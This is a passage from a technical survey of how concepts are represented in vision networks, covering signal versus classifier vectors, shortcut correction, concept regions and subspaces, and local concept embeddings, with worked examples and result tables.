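| ResNet-18, timestamp | 54 | 60 | 73 | 84 → 76 |
| EfficientNet-B0, timestamp | 55 | 55 | 61 | 87 → 86 |
| VGG-16, brightness | 50 | 70 | 75 | 78 → 78 |
| ResNet-18, brightness | 48 | 74 | 67 | 76 → 75 |
| EfficientNet-B0, brightness | 46 | 50 | 61 | 79 → 74 |

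The signal vector performed best in five of the six cases. The margin was very large for timestamps in VGG-16, where the share of the prediction's relevance that fell on the timestamp dropped from 62 percent to 26 percent with the signal vector and to 55 percent with the SVM. However, using the signal vector also lowered ResNet-18's score on clean skin images by eight points.

Correction worked less well for artefacts that were already in the skin photographs. In VGG-16, correction with the signal vector raised accuracy on images with a pasted-in ruler from 72 to 79 percent, compared with 77 percent for the best classifier. For skin markings, no method improved on 75 percent. In EfficientNet-B0, correcting for band-aids with the signal vector lowered accuracy by three points on images with band-aids and by three points on images without them. Pahde and colleagues point out that this network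 hardly relied on band-aids before correction, and that their automatic method for cutting out artefacts makes errors.

These corrections also need labels that show which images contain the artefact. The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* notes that users rarely have such labels, and that automated labelling works poorly when only a few images break the link between artefact and class.

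### Reading a concept and changing it

Pahde and colleagues expect a classifier's vector to do better than the signal direction when the task is to decide whether an image contains a concept. Their example is the concept bottleneck model, which scores an image on a list of concepts and then predicts the class from those scores.

Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, go further and give every concept two directions. The *decoding* direction reads how strongly the concept is present at each image position, and the *encoding* direction describes how the concept changes the activations. They follow a model in which an activation is

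$$x = \alpha s + \beta d$$

where $s$ is the signal direction, $\alpha$ the strength of the concept, and $\beta d$ unrelated variation.

Let $s$ be (1, 0) and $d$ be (1, 1). An activation of (3, 2) then contains one unit of the concept and two of the unrelated variation. Measuring the concept requires weights that cancel $d$, such as (1, −1), which give 3 − 2 = 1. Reading along $s$ would give 3. But adding one unit of the concept requires moving along $s$, to (4, 2). Moving by (1, −1) instead leads to (4, 1), which raises the concept from one unit to three and lowers the unrelated variation from two units to one.

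Some explanations need both directions. To compute how much a concept at one position contributed to a class score, Doumanoglou and colleagues multiply the encoding direction's effect on the class by the amount of the concept at that position relative to a baseline, as measured with the decoding direction. Using the two directions for different purposes settles much of the dispute, since Net2Vec's masks measure where a concept is present, while TCAV and shortcut correction concern what would happen if the concept changed.

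### When concepts occur together

The case for the signal direction depends on the other variation being unrelated to the concept, but real concepts often occur together. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (Erogullari et al., 2025) gives the example of beards and neckties, which often appear together in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. A difference of means for beards then also contains some of the signal for neckties.

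One of their experiments shows how much. They planted timestamps in portraits and added a white box to 50 percent of the images with a timestamp and 10 percent of those without. If $s$ is the effect of the timestamp, $r$ the effect of the box, and the two effects simply add up, then, leaving other differences between the groups aside,

$$\mu_+ - \mu_- = s + (0.5 - 0.1)\,r$$

With $s$ = (1, 0) and $r$ = (0, 1), the "timestamp" vector is (1, 0.4), 22 degrees from the true direction. More images would not reduce the error, because it comes from how the concepts occur together and not from chance.

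In this situation a classifier's direction can even be closer to the signal. If the activations contain only these two effects, an SVM separates images with and without timestamps along (1, 0) and gives the box no weight. As noise increases, the box becomes useful extra evidence and a classifier gives it weight too, so neither method is safe in general.

Information about the class can enter the vector in the same way. Erogullari and colleagues put timestamps on 40 percent of the blond portraits and 0.5 percent of the others, so comparing all the images with timestamps to all those without also compares blond hair with other hair. Comparing only blond portraits with and without timestamps would avoid this, if there are enough of both.

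*ICON decomposition*, another paper Pahde co-authored, reports false alarms from signal vectors. The test used a VGG-16 that had learned to associate a microscope-lens artefact with melanoma, but whose training images contained no timestamps. The test images contained both, and the correlation between them rose from 0.32 to 0.95. TCAV with signal vectors gave the timestamp about 9 percent of the total importance among 18 variables. The correct share was zero, and an even split would have been 5.6 percent. With classifier vectors, the timestamp's share varied between 0.5 and 11 percent. The share from signal vectors hardly changed as the correlation rose, so correlation with the microscope artefact probably doesn't fully explain the false alarms.

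### Separating correlated vectors

Erogullari and colleagues try to fix the overlap by fitting all the vectors together and penalising any pair that is not perpendicular. With the vectors as the rows of a matrix $C$, the loss becomes

$$L = L_{\text{signal}} + \alpha\,\lVert C C^{\top} - I \rVert^2$$

The entries of $CC^{\top}$ are the similarities between vectors, and $I$ is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A small $\alpha$ leaves the original vectors almost unchanged, while a very large one produces perpendicular vectors that no longer match their concepts.

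In VGG-16 and ResNet-18, 300 rounds of this training made the vectors for the 40 CelebA attributes almost perpendicular to one another and only slightly reduced how well they separated images on average. Separation improved most for "pale skin" and declined most for "young".

The perpendicular vectors also had fewer side effects. When Erogullari and colleagues added the original "necktie" vector to the internal code of an image generator, the people in the pictures also gained moustaches and glasses. The perpendicular vector mainly added the necktie. In the timestamp experiment, subtracting the original timestamp vector from a trained network's activations improved accuracy slightly on images with timestamps but reduced it sharply on clean ones. Subtracting the perpendicular vector gave good accuracy on both.

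These results do not show that the perpendicular vectors are the true ones. A network may well encode beards and moustaches along similar directions because they look alike, and the penalty would remove that similarity along with the statistical error. Erogullari and colleagues monitor the vectors' correctness by how well they separate images, but Pahde and colleagues had already shown that a vector can separate images better while pointing further from the signal. Comparing the new vectors with paired images would be a more direct check. Research on language models gives a further reason for caution. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) found that changing one feature often affected many concepts, even though the features barely interacted, and concludes that features in separate spaces need not each control a single concept.

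*ConceptBasis* (Zhou and Gerych, 2026) uses joint regression to predict the activations from all the concept labels at once, with a ridge penalty for stability. This extends the regression of Pahde and colleagues from one label to many. Each vector then estimates what its concept adds when the other labels stay fixed. In the timestamp example, the regression would attribute the box's effect to the box and return (1, 0) for the timestamp. Joint regression does not force the vectors apart, so it could also find similar directions for two concepts that really had them.

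Zhou and Gerych tested this with 256 concepts on the outputs of a model that relates images to text, so the numbers may not carry over to convolutional layers. Replacing differences of means with joint regression lowered the typical similarity between vectors from 0.171 to 0.111, still above the roughly 0.06 expected by chance. Much of the overlap therefore came from concepts occurring together, but some remained after controlling for this. They then trained a small extra network to push the concepts apart, which reduced the similarity to 0.057. This changes the representation, so the resulting vectors no longer describe the original model. Detection was also worse, with an average AUC of 0.868 on 174 of the concepts, compared with 0.907 for differences of means, which can use correlated concepts as clues.

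*ICON decomposition* also considers all concepts together, but it divides up the variance of a layer's activations instead of giving each concept a vector. When two concepts could explain the same variance, it assigns that variance to the one with the stronger link. In the timestamp test, this kept the unseen artefact's share below 1 percent. The rule is a convention, as the paper acknowledges, because the data cannot determine which of two correlated concepts should get the shared variance.

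Both methods can control only for labelled concepts. Zhou and Gerych list this as a limitation, and ICON reports how much variance its concepts leave unexplained. For a network that estimates age from brain scans, 30 concepts and age itself left about 22 percent of the variance in the prediction unexplained. This could be due to missing concepts or a nonlinear encoding, and the method cannot distinguish between them.

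## The view that a concept occupies a region or a subspace

Neither a separating direction nor a signal direction represents a concept well when the concept's examples lie in several parts of feature space. Researchers who take this third view still give each concept one global representation, but they replace the direction with a region or a linear subspace. The region has a curved boundary and can consist of separate pieces. The subspace, such as a plane, contains many directions.

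### Concept activation regions

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, point out that ordinary training does not require a network to make concepts linearly separable. The last layer of a classifier computes a weighted sum for each class, so training pushes the classes apart, but the class labels don't indicate which images share a concept. Their example is the concept "stripes" in a network that distinguishes tigers, zebras, lions and cows.

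Suppose a layer has two channels. Tigers have activations near (1, 1), zebras near (−1, −1), lions near (1, −1) and cows near (−1, 1). A weighted sum of the channels can pick out any one class. For tigers, the weights are equal and positive. But no straight line separates the striped animals, tigers and zebras, from the lions and cows, and the difference between the two groups' means is zero. The striped animals are still easy to identify if the four locations are known.

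Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore replace linear separability with *smoothness*, an assumption from semi-supervised learning. They assume that feature space divides into a region where the concept is mostly present and another where it is mostly absent, and that neighbouring points in a densely populated area belong to the same region. A flat boundary between the regions is a special case.

This requires a measure of closeness, known as a kernel. They mostly use the Gaussian kernel

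$$\kappa(a,b) = e^{-\gamma^2 \lVert a-b\rVert^2}$$

which is 1 for identical activations and falls towards 0 with distance, faster if $\gamma$ is large. The concept density at an activation $a$ is its average closeness to the $N$ examples with the concept minus its average closeness to the $N$ examples without it:

$$\rho(a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\kappa(a,a_n^{+}) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\kappa(a,a_n^{-})$$

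With $\gamma = 1$ and one example per class, the density at the tigers' location is $(1 + e^{-8})/2 - (e^{-4}+e^{-4})/2$, or about 0.48. The density is the same at the zebras' location and about −0.48 at the locations of the lions and cows.

Computing the density requires comparing each new activation with every example. To avoid this, Crabbé and van der Schaar fit a support vector machine (SVM) with the same kernel, because an SVM keeps only the examples that determine the boundary. The concept activation region contains every activation that the SVM assigns to the concept. In the tests on handwritten digits in *Concept Activation Regions*, accuracy stopped improving beyond about 200 examples with the concept and 200 without it.

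A region has no single vector along which to take a derivative, so importance needs a new definition. The TCAR score is the share of a class's images whose activations fall inside the region. If 90 of 100 zebra images fall inside the region for stripes, the score is 0.9. Unlike TCAV, TCAR does not use the rest of the network, so a concept present in every image of a class gets a high score even if the class score does not depend on it.

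### Regions against linear vectors in 2022

Crabbé and van der Schaar compared regions with linear CAVs in three networks: a small one for handwritten digits, another for heartbeat recordings, and an Inception-v3 trained to recognise 200 bird species. Regions detected the concepts more accurately overall, and the advantage was largest in the later layers. In the last hidden layer of Inception-v3, regions averaged 93 percent accuracy on 112 bird attributes. But in a ResNet-50, regions averaged 89 percent and linear CAVs 87 percent, so the benefit depended heavily on the network.

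They attribute this to later layers having fewer axes, which makes it harder to separate examples with a flat boundary. This fits the digit and heartbeat networks, whose last hidden layers have only 5 and 32 units. It does not fit Inception-v3 as well, because 2,048 axes are more than enough to separate 400 training examples, so the linear vectors must have failed to generalise to new images. The two kinds of classifier also used different training procedures, so the shape of the boundary may not account for the whole difference.

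They also checked how closely each score correlated with the true share of a class's images that show the concept:

| Data | TCAR | TCAV |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Heartbeats | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Birds | 0.86 | 0.52 |

This test favours TCAR because, with a perfect concept classifier, TCAR equals the true share, whereas TCAV estimates how the class score responds to the concept. The table confirms that regions detect concepts well, but it provides little evidence about which concepts influence the prediction. TCAV did make some strange associations, such as yellow wings with the American crow.

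Flat boundaries are sometimes enough. Crabbé and van der Schaar used a linear kernel on a network that predicts deaths from prostate cancer, and the resulting flat boundaries identified five tumour grades with 90 to 100 percent accuracy.

A more basic difficulty is that the network may be unable to use a concept that only a curved boundary can detect. After the last hidden layer, a classifier computes only weighted sums. In the example with four animals, it can recognise tigers and zebras separately, but no weighted sum detects stripes in general. The region would correctly describe where striped animals lie, but the final layer could not use it as a single feature. This objection does not apply to earlier layers, because nonlinear steps follow them.

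### Concepts as subspaces

Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, use the same reasoning to justify staying with linear structures in the last hidden layer. They define a concept as a linear subspace, meaning all the weighted combinations of a set of basis vectors:

$$C = \operatorname{span}(c_1, \dots, c_d)$$

A concept vector is the case where the subspace has dimension $d = 1$. With $d = 2$, the concept is a plane, which could represent side views of a wheel along one direction, front views along another, and intermediate views between them.

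Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD) needs no concept labels. A user chooses some images, often from a single class, and treats the activation at each grid position as a separate point. Sparse subspace clustering then approximates each point as a weighted sum of as few other points as possible. A point on a plane through the origin needs only two others from the same plane, so the weights tend to link points that share a subspace. The algorithm then groups points with strong links. Because the grouping does not depend on distance, a faint and a strong version of the same pattern can end up in the same group.

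Principal component analysis (PCA) then finds the directions along which each group varies most. These directions become the basis vectors, and a separate estimate determines how many to keep. A further subspace, the orthogonal complement, contains every direction perpendicular to all the concepts.

Any activation is then the sum of one part from each concept and one part from the complement. Suppose a layer has four channels. Concept A is the plane spanned by (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0), concept B is the line along (0, 1, 1, 0), and the complement is the fourth axis. The activation is (2, 3, 1, 0.5), and the class score uses the weights (2, 1, 2, −1).

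| Part | Share of the activation | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|
| Concept A | (2, 2, 0, 0) | 6 |
| Concept B | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 3 |
| Complement | (0, 0, 0, 0.5) | −0.5 |
| Total | (2, 3, 1, 0.5) | 8.5 |

Only concept B can supply the third channel, so it must contribute one unit of (0, 1, 1, 0). Concept A supplies what remains in the first two channels. Multiplying each concept's part by the class weights gives that concept's relevance. The relevances add up to the class score, apart from the network's added constant. Repeating this at every grid position gives a separate heatmap for each concept.

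A concept's relevance also depends on which other concepts are in the set. Without concept B, concept A would receive (2, 3, 0, 0) and contribute 7.

### How complete a set of subspaces is

The relevances would add up even if the subspaces were random, because the complement absorbs whatever they miss. Vielhaben and colleagues therefore measure how much of the class's weight vector $w$ the concepts cover:

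$$\eta = 1 - \frac{\lVert w^{\perp}\rVert^2}{\lVert w\rVert^2}$$

where $w^{\perp}$ is the part of $w$ that lies in the complement. In the example, $\lVert w\rVert^2$ is 10 and $\lVert w^{\perp}\rVert^2$ is 1, so the concepts have a completeness of 0.9.

For ten ImageNet classes in a ResNet-50, MCD needed an average of 4.8 concepts to reach a completeness of 0.5. Each concept had about 44 dimensions, for a total of about 212 out of 2,048. Random subspaces of that total size would cover only about 10 percent of $w$, so MCD found directions that mattered to the classes.

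Vielhaben and colleagues stress that PCA applied directly to the activations, with one direction per concept, needed 146.7 concepts, about 30 times as many as MCD, to reach the same completeness. But MCD used more directions in total, 212 compared with PCA's 147. Its subspaces give a person fewer concepts to examine because each one contains more directions.

In another test, they painted over the image areas belonging to each concept, starting with the most relevant, and measured how quickly the network's accuracy fell. MCD caused the steepest fall among the methods that found more than one relevant concept. When they forced the subspaces to be perpendicular, accuracy stopped falling after the first concept because the others hardly contributed. For a golden retriever, the perpendicular versions failed to separate the head from the fur. This supports the worry that making correlated concept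 vectors perpendicular also removes similarities that the network encodes.

Completeness also differed between two ResNet-50s trained differently. For the class "beach wagon", five concepts reached a completeness of 0.89 in the older network and 0.49 in the newer one, whose classes apparently depend on a wider range of directions.

Forty-four dimensions per concept may be more than concepts need. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) credit MCD as the first method to treat concepts as truly multi-dimensional, but object that its clustering assigns each activation to only one subspace. The activation for a patch showing a wheel in shadow, for example, should be the sum of a point in a "wheel" subspace and one in a "shadow" subspace. Their method learns to reconstruct each activation from a few small subspaces. In DINOv3, a vision transformer, these subspaces used about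 three dimensions on average, even when up to 16 were available. The two figures come from different networks, but a subspace would naturally need more dimensions if it also had to represent everything else at the same position.

Fel and colleagues also re-examined the curve detectors in GoogLeNet, each of which responds to a narrow range of orientations. One subspace covered all the orientations, and the activations in it formed a closed loop as a curve turned through 360 degrees. Averaging around the loop to get a single vector would lose the orientation and leave at most a general direction for "curve".

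### Making the subspaces understandable

In *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues (2025) found that people struggled with MCD's explanations. Its heatmaps follow the coarse grid of the last layer, so the highlighted areas are blocky and often don't match the outline of anything in the image. Their version, HU-MCD, first cuts each image into segments with the Segment Anything Model, a network that outlines objects and their parts. It then clusters the segments' activations, one per segment.

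A segment is hard to run through a network built for whole rectangular images. Filling the surroundings with grey can affect the prediction, because the network may respond to the grey or to the shape of its edge. Grobrügge and colleagues instead pass the segment's mask through the layers along with the image and discard values that depend only on pixels outside the segment. The subspaces, relevances and completeness score then work much as in MCD.

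They tested the result with 41 online participants. Each question showed an image with one area highlighted and five groups of example images, each group representing a concept from the same class. Participants had to say which group the highlighted area belonged to, and could pick up to three groups or none. They also marked the groups they could recognise and described them in one or two words. The comparison included ACE, an earlier method that also clusters image segments.

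| Result, in percent | HU-MCD | MCD | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct group | 70 | 31 | 43 |
| Recognisable concepts | 67 | 50 | 46 |
| Recognisable, with a distinct description | 61 | 38 | 38 |

MCD scored only somewhat above the 20 percent expected from guessing, even though participants recognised half of its concepts. Grobrügge and colleagues explain that its concepts within a class looked very similar, so people could recognise each one but not tell them apart.

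The improvement for human readers is large, but it partly reflects human ideas about how to divide a picture, since the segmentation model learned from masks that people had annotated. Vielhaben and colleagues had criticised ACE because its segments need not be meaningful to the network. Still, HU-MCD did better than MCD when Grobrügge and colleagues removed concepts from images, and at least as well when they added them back. Cleaner outlines might explain some of this, because fewer of the removed pixels are background.

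Segments also limit which concepts the method can find. HU-MCD found human hands among the concepts for "tailed frog", which is a useful sign of a possible shortcut, but according to *ConceptScope* (2025), it has difficulty with textures, colours and subtypes. For example, it finds "airplane", "airplane tail" and "sky" but does not distinguish commercial from military aircraft.

### Reading, steering and comparing

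A subspace is harder to interpret than a single concept vector. In the last hidden layer of ResNet-50, a concept vector has 2,048 weights, while specifying a 44-dimensional subspace takes about 90,000 numbers. The subspace's basis can also be rotated without changing the subspace, so the individual basis vectors may not mean anything. A curved region is even harder to interpret because its definition is a weighted list of examples.

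Steering, or changing an activation to contain more of a concept, also becomes more complicated. *Concept Activation Regions* proposes following the gradient of the concept density, which gives a different direction at each point. In the example with four animals, the density at (1, −0.5), near the lions, increases fastest almost straight up, towards the tigers. At (−1, 0.5), near the cows, it increases fastest almost straight down, towards the zebras. Both moves add stripes but go in nearly opposite directions, so no single vector could replace them.

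Two concept vectors can be compared by their cosine similarity, which is a single number. To compare two regions, Crabbé and van der Schaar divide the number of images that lie in both by the number that lie in either, so the result depends on which images are used. Two subspaces can have several angles between them, which Vielhaben and colleagues combine into a single distance. For MCD, this distance between concepts of the same class averaged 1.19 radians, or about 68 degrees, where 90 degrees would mean perpendicular. But an average can't distinguish concepts that share one direction completely from concepts that share many directions slightly.

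Walker (2024), in *Concept Boundary Vectors*, keeps a single direction but bases it on the local geometry between two concepts. He pairs activations of one concept with the nearest activations of the other, takes the direction across each pair, and fits one vector to all of these directions. On handwritten digits, this vector raised the target digit's score more than a CAV did in almost every case. However, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of examples, and the method still relies on the boundary facing roughly the same way throughout, so the directions around the striped animals would cancel out.

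Regions and subspaces also don't solve the problem of concept overlap. Two regions can intersect, as they should when one bird has both a striped back and a white breast. But different concepts can also have similar vectors, as Mikriukov and colleagues found. If some buses have nearly the same activations as cars, a strict boundary for "car" has to include those buses or exclude the cars near them. The density would be close to zero around those buses and cars, which indicates uncertainty, but the SVM's yes-or-no answer doesn't show it.

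MCD has a related problem. Vielhaben and colleagues assume that no two subspaces share a direction, but this doesn't guarantee that an activation can be split among them in only one way. For example, no two of the lines along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) share a direction, yet the activation (1, 1) could be one unit of the third concept or one unit each of the first two.

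## The view that each image should first get its own vector

A region or a subspace can represent varied examples, but it is fitted to many examples together, so it doesn't give each image its own representation to compare with the others. In *GCPV*, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023) instead fit a separate vector to every image that shows the concept, group similar vectors, and only then average them. The shape of the resulting cloud of local concept vectors can reveal sub-concepts, outliers and concepts that the network hardly distinguishes.

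In a November 2023 paper, Mikriukov and colleagues called the local vectors guided concept projection vectors (GCPVs). By March 2025, they had revised the paper into *Local Concept Embeddings* and renamed the vectors LoCEs. They kept the idea but changed the loss, the starting weights and the number of training steps.

### Fitting a vector to one mask

Both versions start with one image, one layer and a hand-drawn mask of the concept. They look for channel weights whose weighted sum, enlarged and passed through the sigmoid, reproduces the mask. The 2023 version minimises

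$$L = \frac{1}{hw}\sum_{\text{pixels}} \lvert \sigma(P) - c \rvert + \frac{1}{C}\big(\lVert v\rVert_1 + \lVert v\rVert_2\big)$$

where $P$ is the enlarged weighted sum, $c$ is 1 on the concept and 0 elsewhere, and $hw$ is the number of pixels. The first term is the average error of the mask. The second penalises large weights: $\lVert v\rVert_1$ is the sum of their absolute values, $\lVert v\rVert_2$ is the length of the vector, and $C$ is the number of channels.

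All weights start at 1, and training runs for 200 steps. A vector of zeros would have a loss of 0.5, because every pixel would get the value 0.5 and the penalty would be zero. Any vector with a lower loss must have an average absolute weight below 0.5, so training has to shrink most of the weights considerably.

The error term treats all pixels alike, so unlike Net2Vec's loss, it does not compensate for an object's small size. Mikriukov and colleagues left out masks that covered less than 2.5 percent or more than 80 percent of the image.

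The 2025 version uses Net2Vec's loss instead. The weights start at 0, training takes 50 steps, and both the mask and the activations are 100 by 100 pixels. Vision transformers store an image as a list of patches, so Mikriukov and colleagues put the patches back into a grid and treat it like an ordinary activation map.

Starting at zero works because the sigmoid then gives every pixel the value one half, where it is most sensitive to changes in the weights. If the loss uses the background share of the same image, the first gradient for each channel is proportional to

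$$\mu_k^{\text{concept}} - \mu_k^{\text{background}}$$

the channel's average activation on the concept minus its average on the rest of the picture. The initial gradient is thus a difference of means within a single image. AdamW, the training algorithm in both versions, scales each channel's steps separately, so the first step moves every weight by about 0.1, up if the channel is more active on the concept and down if it is less active. Later steps adjust the weights to each other.

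### Clustering and averaging

Mikriukov and colleagues group the local vectors with Ward's method, which starts with every vector in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose union adds least to the variation within clusters. The cost of merging clusters $A$ and $B$ is

$$\frac{|A|\,|B|}{|A|+|B|}\,\lVert \mu_A - \mu_B\rVert^2$$

where $|A|$ is the number of vectors in $A$ and $\mu_A$ is their mean. For the local vectors (2, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 3), the first two merge at a cost of 2, and adding the third costs 12. The mean of the first pair, (3, 0), is a cluster-level concept vector. The mean of all three, (2, 1), is the global concept vector.

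Ward's method uses Euclidean distance, so a vector's length matters as well as its direction. The vectors (1, 0) and (5, 0) produce the same mask after thresholding, yet they are further apart than (1, 0) and (0, 1), which produce different masks. Mikriukov and colleagues decided against scaling the vectors to equal length because this would discard the size of the weights. In the 2023 version, the penalties limit the vectors' length. In the 2025 version, doubling a vector that already separates the mask perfectly lowers the loss further, so its length depends partly on when training stops.

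The merges form a tree, with single images as leaves and all images at the root. To turn the tree into clusters, a program checks its branches, starting at the root. It keeps a branch as one cluster if more than 80 percent of the branch's vectors belong to the same concept (a purity above 0.8). It also keeps any branch that contains less than 5 percent of all vectors, however mixed. It splits all other branches and checks both parts the same way.

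For example, suppose the tree contains local vectors from 50 images of cats, 30 of cars and 20 of buses.

| Branch | Cats | Cars | Buses | Purity | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root | 50 | 30 | 20 | 0.50 | split into A and B |
| A | 48 | 2 | 0 | 0.96 | keep |
| B | 2 | 28 | 20 | 0.56 | split into C and D |
| C | 0 | 25 | 5 | 0.83 | keep |
| D | 2 | 3 | 15 | 0.75 | split into E and F |
| E | 0 | 1 | 15 | 0.94 | keep |
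| F | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.50 | keep, fewer than 5 vectors |

The 5 percent in the 2023 version only determines when splitting stops. Mikriukov and colleagues describe it as a minimum cluster size, but clusters can be smaller. Cluster F has only four vectors, and a larger mixed branch could even split off a single image.

The purity rule cannot find sub-concepts when all the images show the same concept, because the root then has a purity of 1 and the program stops there. In this case, the user chooses a merging distance at which to cut the tree. A lower cut gives more sub-concepts, so the user partly decides how many there are.

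A cluster-level vector can directly predict a mask for a new photograph. If the photograph already has a mask, one can fit a local vector to it and assign that vector to the concept of the nearest cluster mean, or to the most common concept among its nearest neighbours.

### Gaussian mixtures as an alternative

In 2023, Mikriukov and colleagues ruled out compressing the vectors before clustering because compression might remove important information. The 2025 version adds a method that compresses them. UMAP, an algorithm designed to keep neighbouring points close together, places each local vector on a two-dimensional map. A Gaussian mixture model then represents the points as a sum of oval clouds, each with its own centre, shape and share of the points.

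The number of clouds comes from the Bayesian information criterion,

$$\text{BIC} = q \ln n - 2 \ln \hat{L}$$

where $q$ is the number of fitted values, $n$ is the number of points and $\hat{L}$ is the likelihood of the points under the model. Lower is better. In two dimensions, each further cloud adds six fitted values, so with 100 points it must raise $\ln \hat{L}$ by about 14 to be worth including. Mikriukov and colleagues tried between 1 and 40 clouds.

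Mikriukov and colleagues fitted mixtures both to each concept separately and to all concepts together. Several clouds within one concept suggest sub-concepts, and a cloud that covers several concepts suggests that those concepts overlap. The maps are much easier to read than a tree with thousands of leaves, but the researchers acknowledge that UMAP can distort distances. A pattern is therefore more convincing when it appears in both the map and the tree. To get a concept vector for a cloud, one has to average the original local vectors rather than their positions on the map.

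### Measuring purity, separation and outliers

The purity of a whole clustering is the share of vectors that belong to the most common concept of their cluster:

$$\text{Purity} = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{Q}\max_{\text{concept}} |Q \cap V_{\text{concept}}|$$

Here $V$ is the set of all vectors and each $Q$ is a cluster. In the example with cats, cars and buses, purity is (48 + 25 + 15 + 2)/100, or 0.90. Purity would be 1 if every vector had its own cluster, so Mikriukov and colleagues always report the number of clusters alongside it. Ideally there would be one pure cluster for each concept.

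*Concept separation* measures how well the network distinguishes one concept from another, or from all the others, based on the distances between their sets of local vectors. Low separation points to possible overlap. A second metric measures overlap directly, as the share of concept A's vectors that are closer to some vector of concept B than to any other vector of A.

Overlap can differ greatly between the two directions. If cars are at 1, 2, 3 and 6 on a line and trucks are at 5 and 7, only the car at 6 has a truck as its nearest neighbour, so the overlap is 0.25 for cars. Both trucks are closer to that car than to each other, so the overlap is 1 for trucks. A concept with many images also has more chances to supply a near neighbour. Mikriukov and colleagues think this is why cars are so often the nearest neighbours of other vehicles in their data.

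To find outliers, they add up the distances from each local vector to all others of the same concept and rank the images by the total. The top images included a capybara whose mask contained only its outline, a person with only a hand visible, and a cat and a dog together on a sofa. The first is a labelling error, and the other two are difficult pictures.

This ranking does not distinguish a lone outlier from a small but coherent group. Suppose there are 90 nearby cars and 10 distant ones, with cars in the same group at a distance of 1 from one another and cars in different groups at a distance of 5. Each distant car has a total distance of 459 to the other cars and each nearby car a total of 139, so the ten distant cars rank highest even though they form a well-defined sub-concept. In the 2023 version, Mikriukov and colleagues instead repeated the clustering 50 times on random selections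 of images and called an image hard if it landed in a small or impure cluster more than half of the times it was drawn. A distant car would not be called hard under that test as long as its group was pure and large enough.

### Joining vectors from several layers

Different layers may capture different aspects of a concept, such as texture in an early layer and shape in a later one. The 2023 version can therefore fit a local vector in each of several layers, join these vectors end to end, and cluster the joined vectors as before. For example, three layers with 256, 128 and 256 channels would give a joined vector with 640 weights.

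The squared distance between two joined vectors is the sum of the squared distances in the separate layers. If the differences in one layer are ten times as large as in another, that layer adds a hundred times as much to the sum. Without scaling, the layer with the largest weights can largely determine the clusters.

In YOLOv5, an object detector, going from one layer to three brought small but consistent gains. Average purity rose from 0.87 to 0.90, with about ten clusters in both cases. Under a stricter rule, with a purity of 0.9 and a size of 2.5 percent, purity rose from 0.88 to 0.91 and the number of clusters fell from 20 to 17. When the program used cluster means to name the concept of a new mask, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.89 to 0.91.

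In the same experiments, Mikriukov and colleagues replaced the exact outlines with boxes or ellipses, and the purity of the three-layer vectors under the looser rule fell from 0.90 to 0.85. Much of the cluster structure therefore remains when the masks are rough, which matters because outlining objects by hand is the most laborious part of the method.

A joined vector still produces one mask per layer, which the user can view separately or average. The 2025 version leaves multi-layer vectors to future work, but suggests that one could also stack the activations of several layers and fit a single vector to the stack. One layer could then correct another's errors, whereas separate fits require each layer to reproduce the mask alone.

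### Whether a joint fit loses rare variants

To support their warning that a global vector averages out rare variants, Mikriukov and colleagues offer a calculation. Take 100 images of a concept, 10 of which show a particular sub-concept, and draw 10 at random. The chance that all ten show the sub-concept is

$$\frac{1}{\binom{100}{10}} \approx 5.8 \times 10^{-14}$$

and the chance that at least seven do is about 8 in 10 million. They conclude that one could hardly obtain a vector for the sub-concept by fitting global vectors to random samples.

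The arithmetic is correct, but it shows only that random samples will almost never consist mainly of the rare variant, which is a narrower claim than the one about averaging. It does not show how well a vector fitted to all 100 images detects that variant, and Net2Vec can use all 100. A more relevant figure is the chance of missing the variant altogether, which is 33 percent for a sample of 10 and 0.06 percent for a sample of 50.

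Fitting one vector to all the images together can also give a different result from averaging the local vectors. Suppose nearby cars activate channel 1, distant cars activate channel 2, and channel 3 is active everywhere. The local vectors are (1, 0, −1) for 90 nearby cars and (0, 1, −1) for 10 distant ones, so their mean is (0.9, 0.1, −1). The joint fit could instead be (1, 1, −1).

| Activation | Mean of local vectors | Joint vector |
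|---|---|---|
| Nearby car (3, 0, 1) | 1.7 | 2 |
| Distant car (0, 3, 1) | −0.7 | 2 |
| Background (0, 0, 1) | −1 | −1 |

Here the mean of the local vectors misses the distant cars, because averaging shrinks their weight on channel 2 to a tenth. This fits the 2025 tests, in which Net2Vec's vectors outperformed the overall means of local vectors. Separate means for the two clusters would detect both kinds of car.

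The stronger argument for local vectors is that they preserve information about individual images. Nobody could tell from (1, 1, −1) alone that the cars fall into two groups, or which photographs belong to each. The local vectors show both, if the differences between them come from the cars.

### The background in a local vector

Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues (2025) explain in *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs* that Net2Vec has to separate any instance of the concept from any background in the data, while a local vector only has to separate one instance from the background in its own image.

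This can make the vectors for identical objects very different. Suppose channel 1 responds to fur and channel 2 to faces, and the same cat, with activation (2, 2), appears in two photographs. In the first, the cat lies on a fur rug with activation (3, 0). The vector (−1, 2) separates the two, since its dot product is 2 with the cat and −3 with the rug. In the second, the cat sits in front of a portrait with activation (0, 3), and the vector (2, −1) separates them equally well. The cosine similarity between these vectors is −0.8, so they point in nearly opposite directions although the cat has not changed. Their mean, (0.5, 0.5), has a positive dot product with the cat, the rug and the portrait, so it would mark all three.

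Mikriukov and colleagues regard this dependence as useful. Their nearest-neighbour search for a cat beside a monitor or laptop returned other cats with monitors or laptops in the background. A person with a surfboard returned other surfing scenes, and a capybara with a person behind it returned other capybaras with people. They had no separate labels for these combinations. But a search for baseball players also returned skiers, which does not match how people would group the pictures. These are selected examples, and a search using the activations of the whole image might give similar results.

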